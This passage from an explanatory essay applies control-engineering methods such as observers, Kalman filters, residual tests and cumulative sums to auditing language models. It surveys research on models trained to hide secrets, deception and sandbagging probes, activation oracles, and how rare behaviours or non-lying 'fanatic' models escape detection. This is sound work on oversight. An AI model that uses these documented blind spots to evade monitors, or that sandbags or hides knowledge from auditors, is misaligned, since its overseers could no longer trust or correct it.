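This table can have high rank even if the model's last layer is narrow. In a model of width 1, for example, the single number that determines the logits could vary arbitrarily with the combination of history and future, so the rank could grow exponentially with the length of the text.

The researchers calculated parts of the table for five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The largest parts had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, mostly from Wikipedia, with the 50 most likely tokens for each future. Histories with similar rows were often about similar subjects. For example, the closest match to a passage about an airfield in Nigeria was one about a former air base in Canada.

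The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α about 0.536 for OLMo-7b and slightly above 1/2 for most of the other tables. The value 1/2 matters because the table's total squared size is proportional to the sum of i^(−2α), which stays finite for an endless table only if α is above 1/2. For any chosen accuracy, a fixed number of patterns is then enough to approximate the table however large it grows, whereas with α below 1/2 the number has to grow in proportion to the table. An untrained version of OLMo-1b had an α of 0.374, so the structure comes from training, and further tests showed that it appears early.

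The practical benefit is less clear because 0.536 is so close to the threshold. The researchers' bound on the relative error of an approximation with r patterns is proportional to r^(1/2−α), here r^(−0.036). Halving that bound would take more than 200 million times as many patterns. They expect the same decline in the full table because the exponent changed little when they used smaller parts of it. However, they note in their appendix that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the table grows, and a fall of 0.04 would put it below the threshold. The experiments are good evidence of low-rank structure in tables of the size tested, but the claim that it persists across all plausible text is an extrapolation.

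### A linear state model that tokens switch

If the rank were exactly d, a version of Ho and Kalman's result would hold. Golowich and colleagues prove that for every point at which a text can be split into history and future, the table has rank at most d if and only if the following model with d hidden numbers produces the same probabilities:

P(next token) = softmax(B_t x_{t−1})

x_t = A_{z,t} x_{t−1}

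Here z is the token the model has just drawn at step t. Each token has its own matrix A, which updates the state linearly. As in the engineers' version, a change of coordinates leaves all the outputs the same.

Such a model has a compact state but may have very many parameters. With 500 hidden numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the update matrices contain 25 billion entries, even if the same matrices are used at every step. An auditor would therefore gain a simpler kind of description that is not necessarily shorter.

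The type of access determines whether anyone can learn this model efficiently. Even with only two hidden numbers, the model can produce texts in which one bit depends on a secret selection of earlier bits, with occasional errors. Computer scientists widely believe that finding the selection from samples alone is infeasible. But Golowich and colleagues prove that an algorithm with access to logits can learn a good approximation of any exactly low-rank model, with a number of queries polynomial in the rank, vocabulary size, text length and accuracy.

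Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, extended this result to models whose rank is only approximately low. In outline, their algorithm works as follows:

1. It chooses a set of basis histories and a set of test futures.
2. For any new text, it looks for a combination of the basis histories that matches the text's logits on the test futures, and uses that combination to predict the next token.
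3. It samples texts from the real model and checks these predictions on fresh futures.
4. If a prediction fails, it adds the future that exposed the error to the test set and starts again.

Each failure reveals a direction that the test futures had missed, so if the table has rank d, only about d failures can occur at each position in the text.

The paper also explains why sampled futures cannot replace logits. Suppose two tokens have logits of 40 and 0 after one history, and 40 and 20 after another. A million samples would almost certainly contain only the first token in both cases. But a combination of histories may scale the logits down. Dividing them by 40 gives the first token a probability of 73 per cent in the first case and 62 per cent in the second.

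In a demonstration on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, a simplified version of the algorithm learned a model of rank 4,000. The learned model wrote roughly readable sentences, such as "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

### Good on average, but not for every prompt

The theorem does not yet cover the models that the researchers measured. It requires the average error of the best rank-d approximation to fall as 1/d^C, where C is a large constant. In their test on OLMo2-1b, a model with a billion parameters, the error fell as about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, the rank must grow about 1,000-fold to halve the error.

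Even for a model that met this requirement, the guarantee would cover only the average error. The definition averages the error over histories and futures that the model itself tends to write, apart from a random last token in each. Suppose one history in 10,000 mentions the port that triggers the assistant's preference for Arden, and the compact model gets every logit after that history wrong by 5. This adds only 0.0005 to the average error. Random sampling of prompts has the same weakness, but here the approximation may also remove the behaviour from the compact model, because it keeps the patterns that contribute most to the table.

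The guarantee for the learned model has the same limit. It bounds the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to any set of texts. If the original shows a dangerous behaviour in one text in 100,000, a copy without that behaviour can be within a distance of 0.00001. Customers' prompts may also be texts that the model would hardly ever write, so they barely affect the distance. An auditor can therefore use a compact model to summarise common behaviour, but not to rule out rare behaviour.

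A compact model also would not reveal the assistant's aims, because the auditor calculates it entirely from logits, which may not distinguish a goal of promoting Arden from a habit of doing so. Some of the recovered structure may not be specific to the assistant. Golowich and colleagues found that the relationships between histories overlapped substantially in every pair of trained models they compared, so an auditor would probably learn more from the difference between the assistant's table and the base model's than from the assistant's table alone.

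### Below the last layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to deeper layers, because the rest of the network is not linear. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that a better algorithm would not be enough, because much of the information never reaches the output. The argument uses a toy network whose final activations are

g = norm(x + W₂ tanh(W₁x))

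The input x has 64 numbers but varies in only eight directions. W₁ turns these 64 numbers into 32, so it has 32 × 64 = 2,048 weights. No input varies in the other 56 directions, so Khilar could change W₁ in 32 × 56 = 1,792 independent ways (87.5 per cent of its dimensions) without changing any logit beyond rounding error.

Even the size of the hidden layer was impossible to determine from the outputs. Khilar widened the layer from 32 to 34 neurons without changing any output, by adding two neurons whose effects cancelled.

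The logits still carry some information about the lower layer. The singular values of the toy model's logits gave a width of 40, as if the last layer received 40 independent numbers. But the activations lay on a curved surface with eight dimensions, much as a circle is a one-dimensional curve that needs a two-dimensional plane to contain it. By examining small neighbourhoods of points, Khilar estimated the surface's dimension at 7 to 8. In a control without the extra layer, the two estimates were close, at 64 and 62. An auditor who finds a large gap could therefore infer that a nonlinear layer is processing a few underlying quantities, though not what those quantities are.

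In a separate test of the last layer alone, Khilar recovered the correct width of 64 even when the noise was as large as the logits, but the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise. Checking a declared width therefore requires less precise data than recovering the weights.

The problem is more clear-cut in the toy network than it would be in a real model. The toy network's inputs vary in only eight directions, whereas a language model's activations probably vary at least slightly in many more. Some weights would then have a tiny effect on the logits instead of none, which would make them practically rather than structurally non-identifiable. Khilar leaves a proof for realistic architectures to future work.

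The 1,792 undetermined dimensions do not affect the answers to the tested inputs, so they do not matter for an audit limited to those inputs. They would matter if customers sent inputs that varied in the other 56 directions, and the auditor could not tell from the logits what the network would then do. An auditor who also had the activations entering such a layer could at least see which directions the test prompts varied in, and add prompts that vary in others.

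## Estimating internal states from some of the activations

An engineer who has fitted the room's four parameters can use them to track the wall temperature as it changes. The rank test showed that the air thermometer's readings contain enough information to do this, but the formula in that section needs the air temperature's rate of change, which is hard to estimate accurately from noisy readings. Engineers therefore use an observer, an algorithm that runs a model beside the real system and corrects its state estimate with each measurement.

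### The Luenberger observer

David Luenberger described the basic design in the 1960s. The engineer simulates the room from a guess at both temperatures, using the real heater power and outdoor temperature, and adds a correction to each equation:

dT̂i/dt = [a(T̂w − T̂i) + Φ]/Ci + l1(Ti − T̂i)

dT̂w/dt = [a(T̂i − T̂w) + b(Ta − T̂w)]/Cw + l2(Ti − T̂i)

The hats mark estimates, Ti − T̂i is the residual, and the engineer chooses the gains l1 and l2. The second correction uses the error in the estimated air temperature to adjust the estimate of the wall temperature, which no sensor measures.

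Suppose the air is at 18 °C and the wall at 10 °C, as in the cold-wall case, but the engineer guesses 15 °C for the wall. The simulated air stays at 18 °C while the real air cools, so the residual is negative and lowers the wall estimate. With l1 = 2.6 and l2 = 2.9 per hour, the wall estimate is 0.4 °C too high after two hours. Without the corrections, it would still be 3.4 °C too high.

If a system is observable, the engineer can make these errors shrink as fast as they like, but faster shrinking requires larger gains, which also amplify noise. Reducing the time constant of the errors from half an hour to three minutes would require an l2 of about 385. A thermometer error of 0.1 °C would then raise the wall estimate at 38 °C an hour.

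### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, calculates the gains from the uncertainty of the model and the sensor. It is the algorithm that corrected the running estimates in step 4 of the fitting procedure. Besides the state estimate x̂, it keeps a matrix P with the variances and covariances of the errors in that estimate. The predict step moves both forward in time:

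x̂⁻ = F x̂ + G u

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + V

F advances the state by one time step, G gives the effect of the inputs, and V is the covariance of the process noise. The update step then uses the new reading y, whose noise has variance r:

K = P⁻Cᵀ/(C P⁻Cᵀ + r)

x̂ = x̂⁻ + K(y − C x̂⁻)

P = P⁻ − K C P⁻

Suppose the forecast variances are 1 °C² for the air and 2 °C² for the wall, their covariance is 0.8 °C², and the sensor noise variance is 1 °C². The denominator of K is 1 + 1 = 2, so the gains are 1/2 = 0.5 for the air and 0.8/2 = 0.4 for the wall. A reading one degree above the forecast raises the air estimate by 0.5 °C and the wall estimate by 0.4 °C. The wall's variance falls from 2 to 2 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.68 °C².

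The reading changes the wall estimate only because of the assumed covariance. If the covariance were 0, the reading would not change the estimate or its variance. If the covariance were −0.8, the reading would lower the estimate by 0.4 °C and again reduce the variance to 1.68.

The filter calculates this covariance from the room's equations, so nobody measures it. If the errors in the air and wall estimates start out independent, with variances of 1 and 2, their covariance is about 0.19 after one five-minute forecast, because a wall that is warmer than estimated makes the air warmer than forecast. If an engineer had set the coefficient a to 0.5 instead of 1, the covariance would be about half as large.

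If the model is wrong, the filter can therefore give a wrong estimate with a small variance. If the true covariance in the example were 0, the filter would still give a variance of 1.68 for the wall, but the actual variance would be 2.32, which is larger than before the reading. Even a reading ten degrees from the forecast would not change the 1.68, because the formula for P does not contain y.

Both steps assume linear equations. For nonlinear systems, the extended Kalman filter uses linear approximations of the equations around the current estimate. A particle filter instead simulates many possible states and gives more weight to those whose predicted readings are closer to the actual reading.

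Vantilborgh, Lefebvre and Crevecoeur (2023), in *Data-driven Identification of Stochastic System Dynamics under Partial Observability*, tried both approaches on a simulated double pendulum with sensors on only one of its two joints. When they kept the known mechanics and let a neural network learn only the friction, the particle method estimated the motion of the unmeasured joint accurately, and the extended Kalman method was less accurate. When they let a network learn all the dynamics using the particle method, the model predicted the measured joint acceptably for about a second, but its hidden quantities did not correspond to the motion of the other joint.

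### Probes and activation oracles

Auditors of language models usually read hidden states in a different way. A linear probe takes an activation h and calculates

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, such studies flourished between 2016 and 2019 and showed that activations contain many kinds of information.

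A probe estimates part of the state, as an observer does, but most probes have no predict step. They score each activation separately, without a model of how the property changes from one sentence to the next. The auditor therefore has no forecast to compare with the score and no equation for deriving the score's error variance. The value p can be badly wrong as a measure of confidence when the text differs from the training examples.

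This matters when an auditor combines several scores. Suppose a probe flags 90 per cent of deceptive sentences and 10 per cent of honest ones, and the auditor believes that 1 per cent of answers are deceptive throughout. If the probe's errors are independent, three flagged sentences raise the probability that an answer is deceptive to 88 per cent. But if the subject of the conversation causes all the false alarms, the second and third flags add no information, and the probability stays at 8 per cent, where the first flag put it. The auditor needs a model of the errors to know which figure is more accurate.

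Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer written questions about another model's activations. Their oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. They insert each activation v at a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt, by changing the oracle's own activation h to

h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

Because v is divided by its length, the oracle receives only v's direction. In about 600,000 of the million training examples, the oracle had to predict the words before or after the activations. In the rest, it had to answer questions about system prompts or yes-or-no questions about texts. The researchers could grade all the answers without knowing what any activation represents. They did not train the oracle to express uncertainty, and it often guesses.

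*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, developed by Anthropic researchers, that needs no labelled answers. One model describes an activation in words, and a second reconstructs the activation from that description. The reconstruction error is the closest counterpart to an observer's residual.

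A description can have a small reconstruction error and still be false. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training made the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that reconstruction kept improving during training while some useful information, such as how a model was solving a mathematics problem, appeared less often in the descriptions. To reduce unsupported details, Chen modelled all the activations that would fit a description instead of predicting a single one. This is closer to how a filter treats uncertainty, and it slowed the growth of unsupported details in three families of models.

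### Models that keep a secret

To measure how well these tools work, researchers need models whose internal state they already know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. They then gave the output of various tools to a smaller language model, which acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret.

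| Secret | Model | Auditor's task | Where the researchers read activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word that the model hints at but never writes | Gemma 2 9B | One open guess | Layer 32, at the tokens that open the model's turn |
| An instruction in the prompt, encoded in Base64 | Llama 3.3 70B | Five guesses, with the best one counted | Layer 50, at the encoded instruction |
| The user's gender | Gemma 2 9B | A choice of two | Layer 23, at words such as "I" and "my" |

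Several methods needed no internal access. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. The researchers also had the model write the user's next message and tried a long prompt of examples in which assistants reveal secrets.

The methods that used internal access included the logit lens, which converts an activation from a middle layer directly into token scores, and sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into features that people can interpret. Another method added random noise to the activations.

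With direct requests for the secret, prefilling and writing the user's message each had success rates above 90 per cent for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped with these two secrets, but less. The long prompt and the noise hardly helped. None of the methods worked well on the secret word, partly because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for the word in another language made prefilling work better.

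The success rate also depended on the wording of the prefill. In preliminary tests on gender, where guessing would be right half the time, ten prefills had success rates from 45 to 88 per cent.

Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results from activations by noting that a model can refuse a direct demand without using its secret. The activations may then contain little trace of it, just as temperature readings from a room held at constant temperature can't be used to estimate its heat capacity. With ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint, the activation tools clearly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. They gave almost no benefit on the original models, which had no secret.

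Karvonen and colleagues later tested their oracles on the same kinds of secret. The oracle found the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier activation-based method. On the encoded instruction, the two scored 59 and 52 per cent, but prefilling still did far better. An auditor should therefore start with the text methods, which need fewer resources. The tool comparison in *AuditBench* supports the same conclusion.

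The way researchers train the test models can also inflate these results. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and user-gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. The secret biased the activations so strongly that tools with internal access looked unrealistically good at finding the word. For the published version, they mixed in ten unrelated examples for every secret-related one.

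### Oracles on harder questions

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the published oracles on other safety questions in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026). They judged 49.4 per cent of the answers in one test to be vague or generic. They suspected that oracles often reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that, in which case an auditor could answer by reading the text instead.

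To check, the researchers collected 54 short fragments, such as "No, because it's a", from a model's reasoning about mathematics problems. Each fragment could appear whether or not the problem omitted necessary information. The words were the same in both cases, but the activations differed. For 53 of the 54 fragments, the oracle gave both versions the same classification, and it never identified the missing information. The oracle did better when the researchers added a small "pirate" vector to a model's activations, detecting the change before it was visible in the model's text.

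Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that part of the problem is calibration. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle was only 50 per cent accurate because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Its scores for "Yes" and "No" were more informative, with an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. An auditor should therefore ask for the oracle's scores as well as its answers.

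Bauer and colleagues also tried a substitute for the missing error variance, asking the oracle for a model's secret word ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent but gave an answer in only 19.4 per cent of cases. Better training data and activations from more layers made their oracles less vague. However, oracles trained for specific tasks matched simple linear probes but never clearly beat them.

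Comparing an oracle's answers with one another cannot reveal an error that it makes every time. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found such an error in oracles for models that give hints about a secret word. An oracle trained on the original model named the word in 94 per cent of tests. The figure was 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35 per cent for those trained on a model with the same secret.

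Linear probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached them. They may have failed because the secret was present throughout training and so never helped them distinguish one answer from another. The effect was smaller in models that firmly refused to discuss their secret. The 94 per cent is also probably inflated, because these models had no unrelated conversations mixed into their training. Still, the result suggests that an auditor should not assume that an oracle trained on the audited model is better than one trained on its base model.

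### Probes in new settings

A probe can fail in a new setting even when the activations contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on role-play scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and applied it to three other situations. In two of them, a model acting as a trader reports on or answers questions about an illegal trade. In the third, sandbagging, a model deliberately does badly on a test.

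| Test setting | Role-play probe | After selecting directions by description | After selecting directions with labels from the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on the trade | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The figures are AUROCs. The probe already scored 0.874 in the remaining setting, where the trader answers questions. Probes trained directly on the new settings scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so a better direction existed and the role-play probe had learned the wrong one.

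Yoo and Skapars improved the probe by restricting it to a few of the main directions in which the role-play activations vary. For the middle column, a language model described these directions and, without seeing the new settings, chose the ones that seemed likely to apply elsewhere. This worked well for the trading reports but helped only slightly with sandbagging. The last column shows what is possible in principle, because an auditor who had labels from the new setting could train a new probe on them.

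Different kinds of deception may also need different probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes an experiment with 16 probes, each trained to detect one type of deception. Only eight were among the three best at detecting their own type. About three would be expected to do so by chance, so the specialized training had some effect, but an auditor could not reliably choose the right probe by the type it was trained for.

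### Why "deceptive" is harder to calibrate than a temperature

An engineer can check the wall estimate against a thermometer in the wall, and that thermometer against melting ice. To check an estimate of deception, an auditor needs examples known to be deceptive or honest, but no instrument measures deception independently.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. To apply this label, someone has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Their examples show how uncertain that can be:

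- Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice. The model may only have learned a reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe anything.
- A model told to play a dishonest character may be following instructions in a fiction.
- A prompt can change what a model treats as true, so an answer that contradicts its earlier statements may still be honest in the new context.

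Smith and colleagues suggest distinguishing a reflex from a strategy by changing the situation and observing whether the model's behaviour changes with what its audience believes. Each label then requires many tests. Researchers can instead label statements that the model believes to be false, which avoids judging its intentions but still requires knowing its beliefs.

Labels often come from another model. Yoo and Skapars used data that GPT-4o had labelled honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and removed the ambiguous answers. Their AUROCs therefore measure agreement with GPT-4o on the clearer cases, but an auditor also has to deal with the ambiguous ones.

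An auditor using even a well-calibrated deception probe may miss a harmful model that is not lying. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), probes had a detection rate of 96 to 100 per cent on a model trained to lie, but missed a "fanatic", a model that treats its harmful behaviour as right and so is not lying.

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by choosing a label they can check. If the label is "the answer will recommend Arden", the auditor can wait for the purchasing assistant's answer and measure how often the probe is right, but they have no comparable check for "the assistant intends to promote Arden".

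### Choosing which layers to request

Engineers decide where to put sensors by using the observability Gramian from an earlier section to calculate, before installing anything, how much each candidate would reveal. Suppose an engineer can afford one sensor with errors of 0.1 °C and will take twelve readings, five minutes apart. The standard errors for the two starting temperatures are as follows.

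| Sensor | Air temperature | Wall temperature |
|---|---|---|
| In the air | 0.06 °C | 0.13 °C |
| In the wall | 0.47 °C | 0.06 °C |
| Both | 0.04 °C | 0.03 °C |

The air sensor is the better choice for estimating both temperatures, because its Gramian has a determinant of 3.7, compared with 0.4 for the wall sensor. If an engineer needs only the wall temperature, the sensor should go in the wall. The Gramians of two sensors with equal and independent noise add, so the engineer can also calculate what a second sensor would contribute.

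An auditor has no such equations for the property being audited, but can run experiments on an open model whose activations are all available. Bazzani and Mossing similarly added a known concept to the activations at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. Their autoencoder, trained on layer 24, named the concept more reliably from activations at layer 12 or 18. It also found six secret words more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. An autoencoder that received layers 8 to 35 together was better at both tasks.

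Bauer and colleagues found that the best single layer for activation oracles was 62 per cent of the way through the network, and that using five neighbouring layers together was better still. The best depth can depend on the question. Cywiński and colleagues chose layer 32 for the secret word and layer 23 for the user's gender, although both models were versions of Gemma 2 9B. They used layer 50 of the Llama model only because no other layer had a public sparse autoencoder.

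The choice of tokens also matters. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to change its line of reasoning. Its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received the activation of only the last token and 2.10 when it received those of the last 50. It needed activations from about 20 tokens to match a model that read the text instead.

Averaging over more tokens does not always help a tool. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging made a secret word harder to detect, because the word was easiest to read at the start of the model's answer. For invented facts, which affected a whole passage, averaging helped until the window became longer than the passage.

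The auditor of the purchasing assistant could use these methods before negotiating access. The assistant's base model is public, so the auditor could train some copies to prefer one supplier and others to treat suppliers equally, mixing plenty of unrelated text into the training data. The auditor would then record the activations at all 60 layers and test a probe on each layer, using suppliers and requests not in the probe's training data. Starting with the best layer, the auditor would repeatedly add the layer that most improves the combined results, until further layers add little. This avoids requesting neighbouring layers that contain nearly the same information.

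The same experiment would show what the auditor loses by having only layers 20 and 40. If the auditor can detect the planted preferences almost as well from those two layers as from all 60, the firm's offer is probably sufficient for that kind of preference. If a layer between them gives much better detection, the auditor has a specific reason to ask for it.

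## Testing the estimate and detecting later changes

Fitting always produces a best set of parameters, even when the equations are wrong. Engineers therefore try to reject the model after every fit. The simplest test is to predict data not used in the fit. An engineer with two weeks of readings from the room could fit the four parameters to the first week and predict the second. If the errors are much larger in the second week, the model has probably fitted noise in the first, or something about the room has changed.

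### Patterns in the residuals

Even when prediction errors are small, they may contain a pattern. If a model captures everything predictable, each residual is fresh noise, and neither earlier residuals nor earlier inputs help to predict it. MathWorks' *What Is Residual Analysis?* describes a whiteness test for the first condition and an independence test for the second. Lecture slides by Pelckmans (2010) give the two quantities to calculate from N residuals ε and inputs u:

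R_ε(τ) = (1/N) Σ ε(t) ε(t+τ)

R_εu(τ) = (1/N) Σ ε(t) u(t+τ)

The first should be close to zero at every lag τ except τ = 0. The second should be close to zero at negative τ, where the input came before the residual.

Suppose sunlight through a window heats the room, but the model has no term for it. The heat rises from zero at 6:00 to 1.2 kilowatts at noon and falls back to zero at 18:00. Suppose also that the four parameters are right and that each five-minute prediction starts from the true temperatures. At noon the air then warms by 0.1 °C more per step than the model predicts. If the random part of each residual has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, no single reading looks suspicious. But over six days, the 72 residuals from the hour around noon average 0.1 °C, with a standard error of 0.012 °C, while those from the night average about zero.

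The whiteness test detects this pattern without using the time of day. The autocorrelation divided by R_ε(0) is about 0.20 at a lag of five minutes, zero at 12 hours and 0.17 at 24 hours. For 1,728 white residuals, 95 per cent of such values would lie within 0.047 of zero. Later slides by Pelckmans (2015) include an even simpler test, which counts how often the residual changes sign. White residuals change sign at about half of the steps, or about 864 times here, with a standard deviation of 21. The missing sunlight lowers the count to about 755, because runs of positive residuals are common during the day.

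Finding the cause is harder. The engineer could check whether the residuals correlate with a weather station's record of sunlight. Without that record, they might wrongly blame the outdoor temperature term, because outdoor temperature also rises during the day and would correlate with the residuals even if the model handles it correctly. If a thermostat controls the heater, it reduces the power after an unexpected rise in temperature, so the residuals correlate with later heater power even when the model is perfect.

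An observer can also hide part of the error. Under steady sunlight of 1.2 kilowatts that the model omits, the observer from the previous section would settle at a residual of 0.12 °C, with a wall estimate 0.8 °C too high. Without its correction to the wall temperature, the residual would be 0.43 °C. The correction reduces the residual by raising the wall estimate to compensate for the missing sunlight.

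*Validity of the standard cross-correlation test for model structure validation* points out more generally that the standard independence test is valid only under the assumptions it is meant to verify, so it can miss considerable modelling errors. One reason is that engineers calculate the test's limits from the residuals. In the room, the missing sunlight raises the residual variance from 0.010 to 0.0125, which makes the limits 12 per cent wider than they should be. This matters little here, but a larger error would widen the limits more.

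### Model invalidation

Residual tests rely on probabilities. In model invalidation, the engineer instead sets limits on the disturbances and measurement errors considered possible, and a program searches for a combination within those limits with which the model reproduces every reading. If none exists, either the model or the limits must be wrong.

Suppose the readings match the model through a steady, overcast morning. The clouds then part, and 1.2 kilowatts of sunlight warm the air by 0.8 °C in an hour. The engineer allows up to 0.5 kilowatts of unexplained heat and thermometer errors of up to 0.1 °C. One kilowatt of extra heat warms the air by 0.66 °C in an hour, so the allowed heat accounts for 0.33 °C. Errors in the first and last readings could add 0.2 °C. The total is about 0.5 °C, less than the observed 0.8 °C, so the engineer rejects the model. Generous limits can keep almost any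 model from being rejected. With an allowance of 1 kilowatt, for example, the total would be almost 0.9 °C, and the same readings would not contradict the model.

A model that passes all these tests has not been rejected under the inputs in the data, but it could still be wrong. The model without sunlight would pass on readings taken at night. A model with twice the true heat capacities would pass if the heater power and outdoor temperature never changed.

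### Trying to reject an auditor's model

Suppose the auditor of the purchasing assistant concludes that fine-tuning raised the score D by 0.7 on orders above 40,000 dollars and left it unchanged on cheaper ones. Before running further tests, the auditor should write down the predicted score for each new request and how large an error would count against the conclusion, because a bad result is otherwise easy to explain away.

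The new requests should also come from different families. If the auditor wrote the original 400 requests from 20 templates and split them at random, nearly every template would appear on both sides of the split, and the test would mostly measure how well the conclusion fits familiar wording. Holding out whole templates, product categories or languages makes the test more demanding.

The auditor can then compare the residuals, here measured minus predicted D, with features that the conclusion ignores, such as delivery times. A pattern would suggest that the conclusion leaves out something relevant, as with the missing sunlight. But if the auditor checks 20 unrelated features at the 5 per cent level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Dividing the level by 20 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5 per cent.

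These checks test one conclusion about one model. To measure how often the whole procedure misses a flaw or reports a false one, the auditor has to try it on models with planted flaws and on clean ones, without knowing which is which.

### A blinded audit of clinical models

Liu and Yang (2026) ran a trial of this kind in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They used records from the International Stroke Trial to train eight models that predict death or disability from 25 clinical variables. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. They then made three flawed copies of each, for 32 models in all. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had an abrupt step in risk at an arbitrary value, such as a certain age.

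The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It could send any patient data to a model and receive the predictions, but could not see inside the model. The prompt listed the three kinds of problem but did not include the fact that someone had planted them. Liu and Yang set the judging rules before the first run, and a program applied them. Astra audited every model three times.

It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 per cent. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 flawed models, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is 80 to 99 per cent. It missed only the smallest of the reversals.

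False alarms were a bigger issue. Astra reported 1,132 problems, and Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them against the models. A report passed if the problem was present on average and its size was at least 0.25 in log-odds, which means multiplying the odds by at least about 1.3.

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
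| True of some patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Liu and Yang chose the categories for failed reports after seeing the results, so the overall failure rate of 60 per cent is more reliable than the breakdown by category. Most of the failed reports described real but minor features of the models, which an auditor's client would still have to sort through.

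Someone who receives a single report can't tell from its first item whether the model has a serious flaw. Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, but 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed at least one problem, and in 11 of those 21 the first problem listed was not in the model at all. The recipient can, however, have a program check each item against the model, because this requires only queries.

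A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. They knew the three kinds of flaw and gave the script a list of established risk factors, so the comparison with Astra is uneven. The result does show that a simple search can be enough when the auditor knows what to look for. Astra has not been tested on a kind of flaw that the prompt did not name.

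The comparison with weight access was much narrower, covering only two clean neural networks. Astra audited each network with and without its weights loaded into the tool and, as in every audit, wrote a formula to imitate the network. The formulas explained 95.1 per cent of the variation in the networks' predictions with the weights and 94.7 per cent without them. Liu and Yang did not test whether weights help to find flaws. The clinical models have only 25 inputs, which the auditor can vary one at a time, so the 96 per cent success rate cannot be used to predict how well audits of language models would work. The blinding and the fixed rules would transfer more easily to those audits, as would the use of clean models, which *AuditBench* lacks.

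### Detecting a change with a cumulative sum

A successful test describes the system as it was at the time. Someone may later knock a hole in the room's wall, and a firm may update its assistant the day after the audit. An engineer who waits for one very large residual will be slow to notice a small but lasting change. The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations instead. The engineer divides each residual by its standard deviation to get r_t and calculates

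S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + r_t − k)

starting from zero. An alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting the allowance k to half the shift that the engineer wants to catch. For a given rate of false alarms, this choice detects that shift fastest.

For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5. While nothing has changed, each reading lowers S by 0.5 on average, so it keeps returning to zero. After the shift, each reading raises it by 0.5, and it reaches a threshold of 5 after about ten readings. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of readings before an alarm as

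(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1)/(2Δ²)

where Δ is the shift minus k, and b is h + 1.166. When Δ is zero, the formula becomes b².

| Shift, in standard deviations | Average readings before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 938 |
| 0.5 | 38 |
| 1 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 3.9 |

Testing each reading separately, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about 52 readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The figures in the table are for a test that detects only increases. Adding a second sum to detect decreases would halve the interval between false alarms to about 469 readings.

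The calculation assumes that the residuals are independent when nothing has changed, so the model has to pass the whiteness test first. In the room example, where the model omits sunlight, S would cross the threshold by about ten o'clock on most sunny mornings.

For the purchasing assistant, the auditor could measure the average D on 400 fresh requests every week, with a standard error of 0.05. The test would take about ten weeks to detect a rise of 0.05 and about two weeks to detect a rise of 0.2. The baseline also needs to be accurate. If it came from a single batch of 400 requests, it could easily be 0.05 too low, and the auditor would get an alarm after about ten weeks even though nothing had changed. A baseline from 10,000 requests would have a standard error of 0.01.

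### Is it still the same model?

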